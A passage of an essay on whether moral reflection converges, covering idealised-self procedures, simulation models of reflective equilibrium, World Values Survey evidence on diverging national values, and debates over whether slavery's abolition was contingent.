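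Whether the effect would last depends on how people respond to later arguments. Suppose one person hears an argument for eating meat and then one against it, and another person hears them in the reverse order. Both start with a score of zero, arguments for eating meat are worth +1, and arguments against are worth −1. Both then hear four more arguments in the same order: for, against, for, against. The table gives their scores under three rules.

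| Rule for each new argument | After two arguments: "for" first | After two arguments: "against" first | After six: "for" first | After six: "against" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add its value to the score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the score halfway to its value | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| Add its value, but only half if it opposes the current leaning | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

An experiment that stopped after two arguments would find an order effect under both of the lower rules. After four more arguments, the effect would nearly vanish for people who move halfway each time but triple for people who discount opposing arguments. The trolley results look a little more like the bottom row, because the earlier case affects the response to the later one. Two or three judgments are too few to show whether this influence would grow or fade with more cases.

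Even when the effect of the initial order fades, the endpoint may depend on when reflection stops. If the people who move halfway keep hearing the two sides in turn, their scores approach +0.33 after each argument for eating meat and −0.33 after each argument against. They will come to agree with each other at every stage, but neither will settle on an answer.

The longer experiment proposed earlier, in which separate groups hear the same moral arguments in different orders, could show whether order effects fade. Researchers could also tell participants about these effects and ask them to review the cases in reverse order, much as Sobel's testers vary the order of the flavours.

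### When several procedures seem equally good

Carlsmith thinks the deeper difficulty is that nothing makes one procedure the correct one. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with the goal of making paperclips written into its code. An engineer could make Clippy much more intelligent and check that the goal hadn't changed. People have no such line of code, only a mixture of desires, habits and opinions that often conflict. We can't require the procedure to preserve a person's true values, because the procedure is supposed to determine what those values are.

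Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure, starting with a standard that would apply whatever the person's attitudes. The most plausible candidate is full information, since a fully informed person has learned everything the world could teach her. But Carlsmith thinks a fully informed version of himself, whom he calls "galaxy Joe", would be more like a god with a galaxy-sized brain than a well-travelled Carlsmith. Galaxy Joe's ideal world might consist of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons Carlsmith couldn't understand, and he might regard creating happy puppies instead as a terrible mistake. Few people would decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it had become a god, and it is similarly unclear why Carlsmith should defer to galaxy Joe.

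Full information also leaves conflicts between values unresolved. If knowing some of the facts doesn't settle how a person should weigh loyalty against honesty, it's hard to see how knowing all of them would. The procedure could require her to be calm or empathetic as well, but those requirements are value judgments that need their own defence.

A second approach is to use whichever procedure the person already favours. But she may not favour just one. Telling her to settle this by the best procedure would be like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. Her preference might also vary with the weather or the last book she read. And if she learned that her favoured procedure would make her abandon something she cherished, she could reasonably take this as evidence against the procedure, but treating her choice of procedure as final would rule that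 out.

The remaining approach is to use the procedure she would favour after idealisation. This is circular, since she needs a procedure to find out which one her idealised self would favour. Requiring the resulting person to endorse the procedure doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't provide a natural stopping point either. If ten copies of her could spend a thousand years checking each step, a hundred copies could spend a billion years checking the work of those ten.

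A reader of the essay suggested a more gradual method, in which a person makes small improvements and each improved version approves the next. Carlsmith finds this reasonable as a way of getting better advice. The method avoids jumping straight to galaxy Joe, but different first steps could each be approved and still start chains of improvements that lead to very different endpoints. The reader accepts that even the early steps involve value judgments and can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

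Carlsmith treats it as a real possibility that all the reasonable procedures reach the same result. His argument shows only that proponents of the theory can't assume they do.

A person's idealised selves might also agree about some things and not others. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call those lives mistakes without knowing exactly which self to trust. Many useful concepts are similarly vague. Some people are clearly bald, for example, even though baldness has no exact boundary.

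This partial agreement is valuable, but it may not be enough to settle a decision. Suppose three idealised selves all reject option D but rank A, B and C as the three voters at the start of the report do. They can rule out D, but if they choose among the rest by pairwise majority votes, the order of voting decides the winner. Averaging their preferences might avoid the cycle, but the theory would need a justification for averaging.

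Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. He recommends treating idealised selves as advisers and deciding how much to defer to them, even when every idealisation procedure gives the same result. When a friend worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, Carlsmith told him that he could reject that self and its values.

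That last claim is harder to accept than the case against a single privileged procedure. If a person may overrule every version of herself that knows more, it is less clear what could show that her present values are mistaken. Carlsmith can still say that Alfred is wrong about his puppy, because Alfred wants a conscious animal to be happy and his puppy isn't one. But Carlsmith admits he has no complete account of what makes a self-creating choice better than an arbitrary one.

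### Under-defined values

Gloor distinguishes *deferring to reflection* from having *under-defined values*. A person defers to reflection when she treats her current opinions as provisional and gives authority to the values she would hold if she were wise and well informed. Her values are under-defined if nothing about her, including how she would reflect, identifies one set of values as hers. She can defer to reflection without knowing whether her values are under-defined.

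If a person's values are under-defined, she may finish reflecting and still feel undecided, or she may reach a firm conclusion that would have been different if some small detail of the procedure had changed. The second case is harder for her to detect because any single run of reflection would seem conclusive, much as the mix of colours settles down in a single run of the Pólya urn.

How much this matters depends on where the runs differ. If every run ends with her believing she should help the poor, but the runs lead her to different views about the value of creating new people, she may know enough to decide where to send her next donation. She would have less guidance about whether to have children or spend her life trying to prevent human extinction.

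Gloor thinks that people partly discover their values and partly create them, and that nobody can say in general when to stop exploring and commit. A person who doesn't yet understand the main options has good reason to keep an open mind, especially since past societies failed to notice serious wrongs. But in the meantime she still has to judge whom to reflect with, which experiences to try and whether to trust an altered version of herself. Gloor asks why someone who trusts herself to design virtual-reality experiments shouldn't also trust some of her moral convictions, which may be much more familiar to her.

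An early commitment can give a person's values a definite endpoint, but that endpoint still depends on the path. If she would have committed to something else a year earlier, her values depend on when she decided. She may reasonably accept this if she understood the alternatives and still cares about the view she chose.

Gloor thinks it is a problem for people to end up with under-defined values by accident. Suppose a woman refuses to form convictions because she believes that enough reflection will reveal the one correct morality. If she learned that no such morality exists, she might want to reflect differently. Someone who already knew this could choose to remain undecided without making a mistake.

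He compares choosing a moral view to getting fit. An athlete who wants to be as fit as possible may discover that the ideal body for a marathon differs from the ideal body for a sprint, and that the idea of fitness doesn't determine which is better. She can still decide to run marathons without believing that sprinters are wrong.

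## Does reflection bring different people to the same values?

Even if each person's reflection had a single endpoint, people who start with different opinions might reach different ones. Philosophers have mostly studied this question through the method of *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with moral judgments she feels sure of and looks for principles that would account for them. When the two conflict, she revises whichever seems less plausible, and continues until they fit together. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit the idea to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference, and the name to John Rawls, who brought it into ethics.

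Suppose someone finds utilitarianism plausible and so thinks people should do whatever produces the most well-being. She also thinks it wrong to kill a patient for his organs, even to save several other people. She can argue that the two views don't conflict, or she can give one of them up. Rawls wanted people to set aside judgments they make when frightened or upset, or when their own interests are at stake (Lenman 2015, *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*). He allowed judgments at every level of generality, from judgments about particular cases to broad principles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). In *wide* reflective equilibrium, the person also takes account of background theories, such as theories about psychology or society.

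### The no-convergence objection

One person might give up utilitarianism because of the organ case, while another keeps it and accepts the killing. Both could then have consistent views and no reason to change them. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, traces this objection to Peter Singer's 1974 response to Rawls. Singer and many later critics thought reflective equilibrium too conservative, because large differences in people's initial judgments would survive it.

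Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed the objection in 2010 by distinguishing two kinds of convergence. *Intrapersonal convergence* means that one person reaches the same endpoint however she proceeds, and *interpersonal convergence* means that different people reach the same endpoint. They assumed the first for the sake of argument but denied the second, since people with different starting points could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still reach different endpoints. They concluded, in Lenman's summary, that the method has no credibility unless we have some independent reason to trust the judgments it starts from. If we do have such a reason, the method may add little to it.

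Daniel Bonevac (2004) and Tristram McPherson (2015) challenged the assumption that Kelly and McGrath had granted. According to Freivogel, they argued that the endpoint can depend on the order in which a person adjusts her opinions, or on which of several permissible adjustments she chooses. If so, two people might start with identical opinions and still end up disagreeing.

Lenman accepts that the method has no unique endpoint, but he thinks Kelly and McGrath's conclusion assumes that moral inquiry aims to discover facts that hold independently of us. He compares moral inquiry to a political process in which people look for rules they can all accept. They don't need independent proof that their initial judgments are correct, because the aim is to find rules that suit the people who hold those judgments. This answers the complaint about unreliable starting points, but it makes convergence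 between people more important, because people who want shared rules and can't agree on any have failed by their own standards.

### Scoring judgments and principles

These arguments show that careful people could end up with different values, but not how often they would. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a calculation to study it more exactly. In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the valid arguments that connect them. A simulated person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory* is a set of principles from the same list. She can be undecided about some sentences. Her commitments may contain a contradiction she hasn't noticed, but her theory must be consistent.

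Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good her position is:

- *Account* is higher the more closely her commitments match what her theory implies.
- *Systematicity* is higher the more her theory implies with few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is higher the more of her initial commitments she keeps.

Her overall score is

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

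where the three weights add up to 1. She finds the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many positions. She is in *full equilibrium* if no other position would score higher, given where she started, and her theory implies all her commitments and nothing else.

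Freivogel illustrates the model with three judgments about killing one person to save five:

- A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five workmen.

A possible principle is that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the judgments about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. The person can adopt the principle and change her mind about the diversion, or she can keep all three judgments, treat them as her theory, and reject the principle. The table gives the scores for both positions under Beisbart and colleagues' formulas.

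| | Adopt the principle | Keep all three judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.9938 | 0.9125 |
| Score with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.9725 | 0.9750 |

Each measure is 1 − *x*², where *x* is the shortfall. Adopting the principle reverses one initial judgment on a topic with four sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)². For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. A theory made up of the three judgments has two principles beyond the first and implies four sentences, the three judgments and the sentence that the principle is false, so its systematicity is 1 − (2/4)².

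Freivogel mainly uses the weights in the first score, and with them the person gives up her judgment about diverting the trolley. She keeps it with the other weights, which he also tests. Two people can therefore agree about every case and every argument and still reach different conclusions because one cares more about having a simple theory. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should determine the weights.

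The same person can also reach different endpoints when the weights are fixed. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person starts with five judgments. One principle accounts for the first three and contradicts the fourth, while a rival principle accounts for the last three and contradicts the second. The two principles are tied, so the program chooses between them at random. In the run they describe, the person adopts the rival principle and keeps the first judgment as an extra principle. She then removes it from her theory to make the theory simpler, and gives up the judgment as well. If the tie had gone the other way, she would have ended with the other principle and given up the fifth judgment instead.

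### What happens on thousands of topics

Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. The sentences had no content, and a computer generated the arguments at random. It also generated two sets of initial commitments for each topic, making 26,000 starting points.

| Question | Number considered | Number for which the answer was yes |
|---|---|---|
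| Did this start lead to a full equilibrium? | 26,000 starts | 13,621 (52%) |
| If so, did it lead to only one? | 13,621 starts | 10,440 (77%) |
| If both starts on a topic led to only one, was it the same one? | 2,444 pairs | 648 (27%) |

Intrapersonal convergence was common among the starts that reached a full equilibrium, and interpersonal convergence was much rarer. Freivogel leaves out the other starts on the grounds that their endpoints could still be improved, so critics can't fairly blame the method for them. Excluding them makes sense for judging the method at its best, but people who reflect in real life may often stop at such an endpoint, and the 77% figure doesn't apply to them.

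The 27% figure also depends on how he chose the pairs. He spread them evenly by the number of sentences on which the two members of each pair differed, so some pairs began with almost the same commitments and others with very different ones.

Two people can move closer to agreement without reaching the same endpoint. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. At the start, 7% of the pairs were compatible, and 31% were at the end. The average similarity of the commitments in each pair rose from 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical.

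Compatibility rose partly because people removed contradictions from their own views. A person who contradicts herself is incompatible with everyone, and many of the random starting positions contained contradictions, while a full equilibrium contains none. Some pairs therefore became compatible because one or both members became consistent, which is an improvement but not quite what people usually mean by coming to agree.

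Reflection can also create disagreement. Of the pairs that started out compatible, 17% ended up incompatible. In the trolley example, suppose Maya starts with only the judgments about the judge and the bridge, and Tom starts with only the judgment that a bystander may divert the trolley. They don't disagree about anything yet. With Freivogel's main weights, Maya adopts the principle against killing one person to save five, because it accounts for both her judgments, and then infers that the bystander may not divert the trolley. Tom keeps his judgment and infers that the principle is false. Both positions get a perfect score of 1, but Maya and Tom now disagree about both the principle and the bystander. According to Freivogel, such disagreements arise because any theory covering both people's judgments would be unsystematic, so each person chooses a more systematic one that conflicts with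 the other's.

### Can reflection justify anything?

Some critics make the stronger claim that reflective equilibrium could justify almost any opinion. To test this, Freivogel took 30 random topics and ran the model from every possible starting position. Each topic had seven sentences that a person could accept, reject or leave undecided, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 positions, excluding the one with no opinions. In the median topic, 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones.

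Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of opinions. But on all 30 topics, every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint, and so did its negation. Nobody in the trolley example can end up accepting both the principle and the diversion, but some can end up in favour of diverting the trolley and others against it. For someone who wants to know whether to divert it, having few endpoints doesn't help much if they differ on that question.

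By contrast, only 8 of 30,879 individual starting points led to endpoints that together included every sentence and its negation. So nearly all of this freedom comes from differences between people's initial commitments, as Singer and Kelly and McGrath suspected, and not from ties along the way.

Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median number of endpoints per topic |
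|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 33 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |

He thinks systematicity does most to bring people together, because few theories imply a lot from only a few principles. The number of endpoints supports this. It falls from 32 to 16 over the last three rows, as systematicity gets more weight and faithfulness stays the same. But the share of pairs who agree completely doesn't rise steadily in those rows. That share is lowest where faithfulness has the most weight, which gives some support to the complaint that conservatism keeps people apart.

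### Considering one case at a time

A different simulation gives more pessimistic results. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, model people who meet cases one by one, as philosophers do when they think up new thought experiments, instead of having all the sentences in front of them. A case is a series of answers to yes-or-no questions. A principle consists of a standard case and a *tolerance*, which is how much another case can differ from the standard one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them.

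For example, someone might describe promises by whether the person made them freely, understood them, put them in writing, and knows that somebody has relied on them. Suppose her standard case of a binding promise has the first three features but not the fourth, and her principle allows at most one difference from it. She then considers a written promise that the person understood but made under pressure, and that the person knows somebody has relied on. It differs from her standard case in two ways, so her principle implies that it isn't binding, but she feels that it is.

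She can respond in four ways:

- She can suppress her intuition and follow the principle.
- She can postpone the case and consider others first. If she postpones it, she will have to classify it later without the intuition.
- She can allow two differences instead of one. Her principle then makes 11 of the 16 possible promises binding, instead of 5.
- She can change her standard case.

If she changes the standard case, she could make the standard promise one that somebody has relied on, or one that the person made under pressure. Either change would make the new promise binding, but the resulting principles differ on whether 6 of the 16 possible promises are binding. Two people who had agreed about everything so far could therefore disagree about more than a third of the cases after a single clash.

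Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten people at a time and counted the different equilibria the people reached. Each case had five features, which allows for 32 cases and 128 principles, leaving aside those that accept everything or nothing. If people ended with these principles at random, two people would have less than a 1% chance of ending with the same one.

When the ten people started with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle reduced that number considerably, but they still tended to diverge, and diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases. Each intuition can clash with the principle, and different people can resolve each clash differently.

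People who responded to clashes mostly by changing their tolerance ended with fewer different principles than those who mostly changed their standard case, because there are only four levels of tolerance. But some of those who mostly changed their tolerance became so strict that they rejected every case, including their own standard case. People who picked responses at random converged about as little as those who mostly changed their standard case, and even less when at least half the cases came with intuitions.

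The simulated people often reached the same equilibrium, or one of a few, but only if they started with the same principle, responded to clashes in similar ways, ranked the features in the same order of importance, had intuitions about equally many cases, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to meet all these conditions.

They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that people had an intuition to accept a case only if it had a particular feature. The pattern could represent a moral truth that everyone dimly perceives, or just a shared upbringing. It helped only when people had very few intuitions. The benefit was clearest when people had intuitions about 2% of cases, which is less than one case in 32, and was gone by 10%.

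Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that most of the principles weren't close to each other, even among people who had started with the same principle and considered the cases in the same order. If most had been close, the count of different equilibria would have exaggerated the disagreement, since two principles count as different even if they differ over a single case.

### Why the two models give different results

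The order of cases can't matter in Beisbart and colleagues' model, because the person compares every possible theory, and then every possible set of commitments, before making each change. In this model, List's reasoner, who reached opposite conclusions about national service depending on which argument he met first, would consider all four of his claims together. Path-dependence can arise only from the random choice between options that score equally well.

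In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, a person never reconsiders a case once she has accepted or rejected it, and any change to her principle has to respect those earlier decisions. This restriction is very similar to List's rule that earlier commitments override later inclinations. The restriction ensures that everyone reaches an equilibrium, but it also means nobody can undo an early accident.

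Baumgaertner and Lassiter say they chose simplifications that make equilibrium easier to reach, and that real people would therefore converge no better than the simulated ones. This is a reasonable claim about whether each person will reach an equilibrium, but less so about whether several people will reach the same one. People who could reopen old cases might take longer to finish, or never finish, but they might also discover that they had disagreed only because they met the cases in a different order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognise a trade-off of this kind between guaranteeing that each person finishes and helping people agree.

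Real people probably fall somewhere between the two models. They change their minds about old cases, but they can't compare every possible position. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harms even when they are uncertain. The application involves more than a hundred sentences, which would allow over 10⁴⁷ positions. Anyone working on a topic that large has to proceed piece by piece, so the order could matter.

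Baumgaertner and Lassiter present their results as a problem for interpersonal convergence. But ten people who start with the same principle and the same intuitions can equally be seen as ten attempts by one person to reflect on her values. When they end up with different principles, intrapersonal convergence has failed too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter use "intrapersonal convergence" differently, to mean that a person reaches some equilibrium, which all their simulated people do by design.

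### From random sentences to moral opinions

The sentences in Freivogel's simulations have no content, so his results show what people can achieve just by making their views consistent and systematic. The results refute the claim that careful reasoning must lead everyone to the same conclusions. They also refute the claim that reasoning can't bring people any closer together, and they do so without assuming that there are moral facts to discover.

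The percentages don't apply to real moral disagreements. Real people don't start with random opinions. Nearly everyone thinks that cruelty to children is wrong, and shared views like this should make agreement more likely than it was in the simulations. But real topics are also much larger, which allows more ties and more ways of resolving a conflict. Freivogel therefore thinks a unique endpoint is even less likely outside the model. He may be right about agreement on every sentence, but people could still agree about the questions that matter most to them.

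The simulated people also treat all their commitments as equally firm. In practice, someone may be far more certain that it is wrong to kill a patient for his organs than that she should maximise well-being. If most people are surest of the same judgments, they will tend to give up the same principles when a conflict arises. If they are surest of the judgments on which they differ, reflection may make their disagreements harder to resolve. Researchers could investigate this by asking people how confident they are in each judgment and starting the simulations from their answers instead of from random points.

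In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran further numerical tests of models based on Beisbart and colleagues' work. The two simulation studies from 2023 leave out any conversation between the people reflecting, so Maya and Tom never find out that they disagree and can't persuade each other. Freivogel says people who discovered such a disagreement should reconsider whether they were really in equilibrium, but he leaves open whether this would lead to consensus or polarisation.

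Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people would agree faster and more often if they told each other their principles and verdicts. Their examples are judges, who have to rule consistently with earlier decisions, and teachers who tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept. Both practices make people more likely to respond to a clash in the same way. But they could also make the shared verdict depend on who gave theirs first, as happened in the experiment where Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides in different worlds. Discussion might then produce agreement within each community but leave separate communities as far apart as before.

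## Have the values of societies converged?

Unlike Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people, real people trade with one another, go to the same schools and fight wars. Over the past few centuries, many societies have come to share views their ancestors would have rejected. Hardly any government now defends slavery, and most dictatorships claim to be democracies. But since the 1980s, surveys have found countries moving further apart on subjects such as divorce and homosexuality. Whether values have converged therefore depends on which values we compare and over what period.

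### Measuring values

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of people in dozens of countries since 1981, in waves several years apart. Among other things, respondents rate how justifiable divorce is and choose the qualities they consider most important for children to learn. Each wave questions different people, so the survey can show how a population's values have changed but not why any individual changed their mind.

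The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used to summarise the answers. One runs from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values and measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The other runs from *survival* to *self-expression* values and measures how far people plan their lives without regard to obligations to their kin. A country where people stop going to church but still expect children to live near their parents would move along the first scale and hardly at all along the second.

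In 2000 Inglehart and Wayne Baker used the survey to test two old ideas about economic development. Karl Marx had claimed that less developed societies would come to resemble developed ones, whereas Max Weber thought that cultural values had a lasting influence. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, they examined 65 societies containing three-quarters of the world's population and found support for both. Economic development was associated with more tolerant, trusting and participatory values. But despite development, societies with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past still differed in their values, so Inglehart and Baker called cultural change path-dependent.

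Inglehart and Baker also found that the values of people of different religions in the same society differed much less than those of people in different societies, so church teaching doesn't seem to be the main reason a religious heritage lasts. They think the heritage becomes part of a national culture, which schools and the mass media then pass on to everyone.

Their evidence shows that the past still affected values at the end of the twentieth century, which is outcome dependence in Page's sense. But it covers less than two decades and can't show that the differences will last indefinitely.

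### Moving in the same direction and growing apart

Two societies can change in the same direction while the gap between them widens. The table gives examples from the survey. Ratings run from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), and percentages are the share of people who named a quality as important in children.

| Subject | Countries | Earlier survey | Later survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
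| Homosexuality | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Divorce | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Obedience | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Responsibility | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34 to 5 points |

Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canada changed faster. Income per person doubled in both places over the same period, from about $25,000 to $50,000, so a difference in economic growth doesn't explain why Canada changed faster. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong came much closer together on responsibility.

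The first three rows are more typical than the last. Between 1981 and 2022, the average answers of 76 countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that the survey asked in every wave. The spread between countries' answers more than doubled on homosexuality and grew by 61% on euthanasia. Most of this divergence happened because people in rich Western countries became more tolerant of individual choices, while average views in Africa and Asia changed little.

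This is consistent with the World Values Survey's finding that people become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer, while countries keep remarkably stable positions relative to one another. If three countries score 20, 30 and 40 on some scale and each score rises by half, the new scores are 30, 45 and 60. The countries have all moved in the same direction and kept their order, but the gap between the lowest and highest has grown from 20 points to 30.

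A widening gap may also be a stage on the way to agreement. Suppose approval of divorce in one country rises from 10% to 95% over eighty years. A second country follows the same course twenty years later, and a third starts out like the second but stops at 30%.

| Year | First country | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 40 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
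| 60 | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 80 | 95% | 90% | 30% |

After forty years, about as long as the survey has existed, the second and third countries have identical records, and each has fallen 40 points behind the first. One will nearly catch up and the other won't, but no one could tell which from the figures so far.

Some of the later evidence fits the more hopeful case. In 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were clearly further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap didn't clearly change after that. But rich countries may have less room to move once most of their people approve of something, so a pause in the widening doesn't mean other countries have started to catch up.

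The survey has added many countries since 1981, which alone could have made the answers more varied. But the gaps also widened among the 18 countries that took part at least five times. The choice of questions is a harder problem. Countries started close together on subjects that almost everyone condemned in 1981, so they could hardly do anything but move apart. The survey also has no question about whether slavery is acceptable, so it can't measure agreement that people had reached before it began.

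Countries have also become more like their neighbours. Geographical closeness predicted similar values more strongly in the latest wave than in the first, even after allowing for wealth and religion. So values have converged within regions and diverged between them, and someone who studied only Europe might wrongly conclude that values are converging worldwide.

National averages can also hide disagreement. If half a country rates divorce 0 and half rates it 1, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone rated it 0.5. Countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to be further from the world's typical values. For example, Norwegians and Swedes increasingly agree in accepting divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different values. A country could therefore move closer to the rest of the world because its people had become more divided.

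### Wealth and schooling

Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago argues that growing wealth can push cultures apart. In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, he contrasts this view with the impression that cultures are becoming alike because people in Iowa and Dubai drink the same coffee and watch the same programmes. According to *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* (2026), he found that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2017, and then looked for an explanation within China.

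Growing rice traditionally required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, while wheat farmers could work more independently. Talhelm and others have linked this to more collectivist cultures in rice-growing regions. Census records show that the relationship between rice farming and collectivism has become stronger since the 1980s, even as people left farming. People from rice regions are less likely to live alone and more likely to live in three-generation households.

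Talhelm compares wealth to water poured on a seed, which helps the plant grow but doesn't determine what kind of plant it is. A family with more money can buy a flat large enough for the grandparents or a separate flat for the son, and its existing values affect which it chooses. Living arrangements also depend on housing costs, pensions and how many young people have moved to cities, so they don't directly measure what people value. But the case shows that regions under the same government don't necessarily become more alike as they grow richer.

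Schooling seems to have a more uniform effect. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna compared the answers of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries (LSE, *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide*, 2026). In 70% of the countries, people with more education had values significantly closer to those of Americans. For instance, Russians with degrees were much closer to Americans than Russians with little schooling were. Education didn't bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India, and neither income nor social status had the same association with Western values.

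Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. A more optimistic explanation might be that education helps people reason, and that better reasoning leads to these values. Both explanations predict what White and Muthukrishna found, but they would predict different results in a school system with demanding standards and no Western origins. If its graduates also became more individualist and less inclined to conform, that would favour the optimistic explanation. Researchers would also need to compare people before and after their schooling, since those who already hold Western values may be more likely to go to university.

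### The abolition of slavery

The survey leaves out the most important case of moral agreement, which is the rejection of slavery. Slavery existed for thousands of years in societies on every inhabited continent. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was contingent. He doubts that economic change would have ended slavery anyway, and gives much of the credit to a small movement that began among Quakers. One of them, Benjamin Lay, spent decades haranguing his fellow Quakers about the slaves they owned. If such people hadn't succeeded when they did, MacAskill thinks slavery might still be legal and widespread.

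He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who asks in *Moral Capital* (2006) why the British campaign began in the 1780s. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. Brown argues that the American Revolution gave them a reason to act. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and slavery was an obvious example. After losing the war, Britons who worried about the empire's moral standing could improve it by opposing the slave trade. The war also separated the planters of the American South from those of the Caribbean, who might otherwise have defended slavery together in a single empire.

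In the best-known economic explanation of abolition, *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the Caribbean sugar colonies were declining after American independence and that British industry no longer needed the protected trade that enriched those colonies. On this view, abolition succeeded when slavery no longer served the people with the most influence. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still growing and profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade. Ending slavery was also expensive. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of annual government spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing.

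Drescher's evidence counts heavily against the claim that Britain gave up a failing business. It counts less against a broader economic explanation, that the growth of wage labour made slavery seem backward even to people with no money at stake. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both forced millions of people to work in mines and factories, so an industrial economy doesn't by itself make forced labour useless.

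Abolition may instead have had broad moral and political causes that would have brought it about without any particular campaign. Vermont prohibited adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, Pennsylvania began a gradual emancipation in 1780, and Denmark announced in 1792 that it would end its slave trade. These cases were not independent, because the campaigners read one another's pamphlets and Quakers corresponded across the Atlantic. The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, offers better evidence for a separate route. Enslaved people there rebelled in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay that MacAskill co-wrote, attributes much moral progress to oppressed groups acting for themselves. But Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802, and it lasted there until 1848.

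Several kinds of evidence could help to separate these explanations:

- If falling profits were the main cause, slave prices should have fallen before abolition. In the American South they were high and rising on the eve of the Civil War.
- If wage labour changed opinion, support for abolition should have grown first where wage labour did, including in places with few Quakers or evangelical Christians.
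- If the cause was a general moral change, historians should find campaigns against all slavery in societies that had little contact with the Atlantic movement.
- If Brown is right, the letters and speeches of people who joined the campaign in the 1780s should show that the American war affected their decision.

Brown's evidence is of the last kind, and it makes a good case that the British campaign could have started much later, but it doesn't show that slavery would have survived until now. Suppose that the campaign of the 1780s had failed, and that each later generation had some fixed chance of ending slavery. If that chance was 20%, slavery would have had a 13% chance of surviving the nine generations since, and if it was 5%, a 63% chance. The 20% assumption fits the view that abolition was likely sooner or later, and the 5% assumption fits MacAskill's view.

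We can't tell from history which number is closer. Slavery lasted for millennia without provoking a mass movement to end it everywhere, which suggests a low number. But cheap printing, petitions and elected assemblies were new in the eighteenth century, so earlier failures may be weak evidence of what later generations would have done. There is therefore stronger evidence that the timing and route of abolition were contingent than that abolition itself was.

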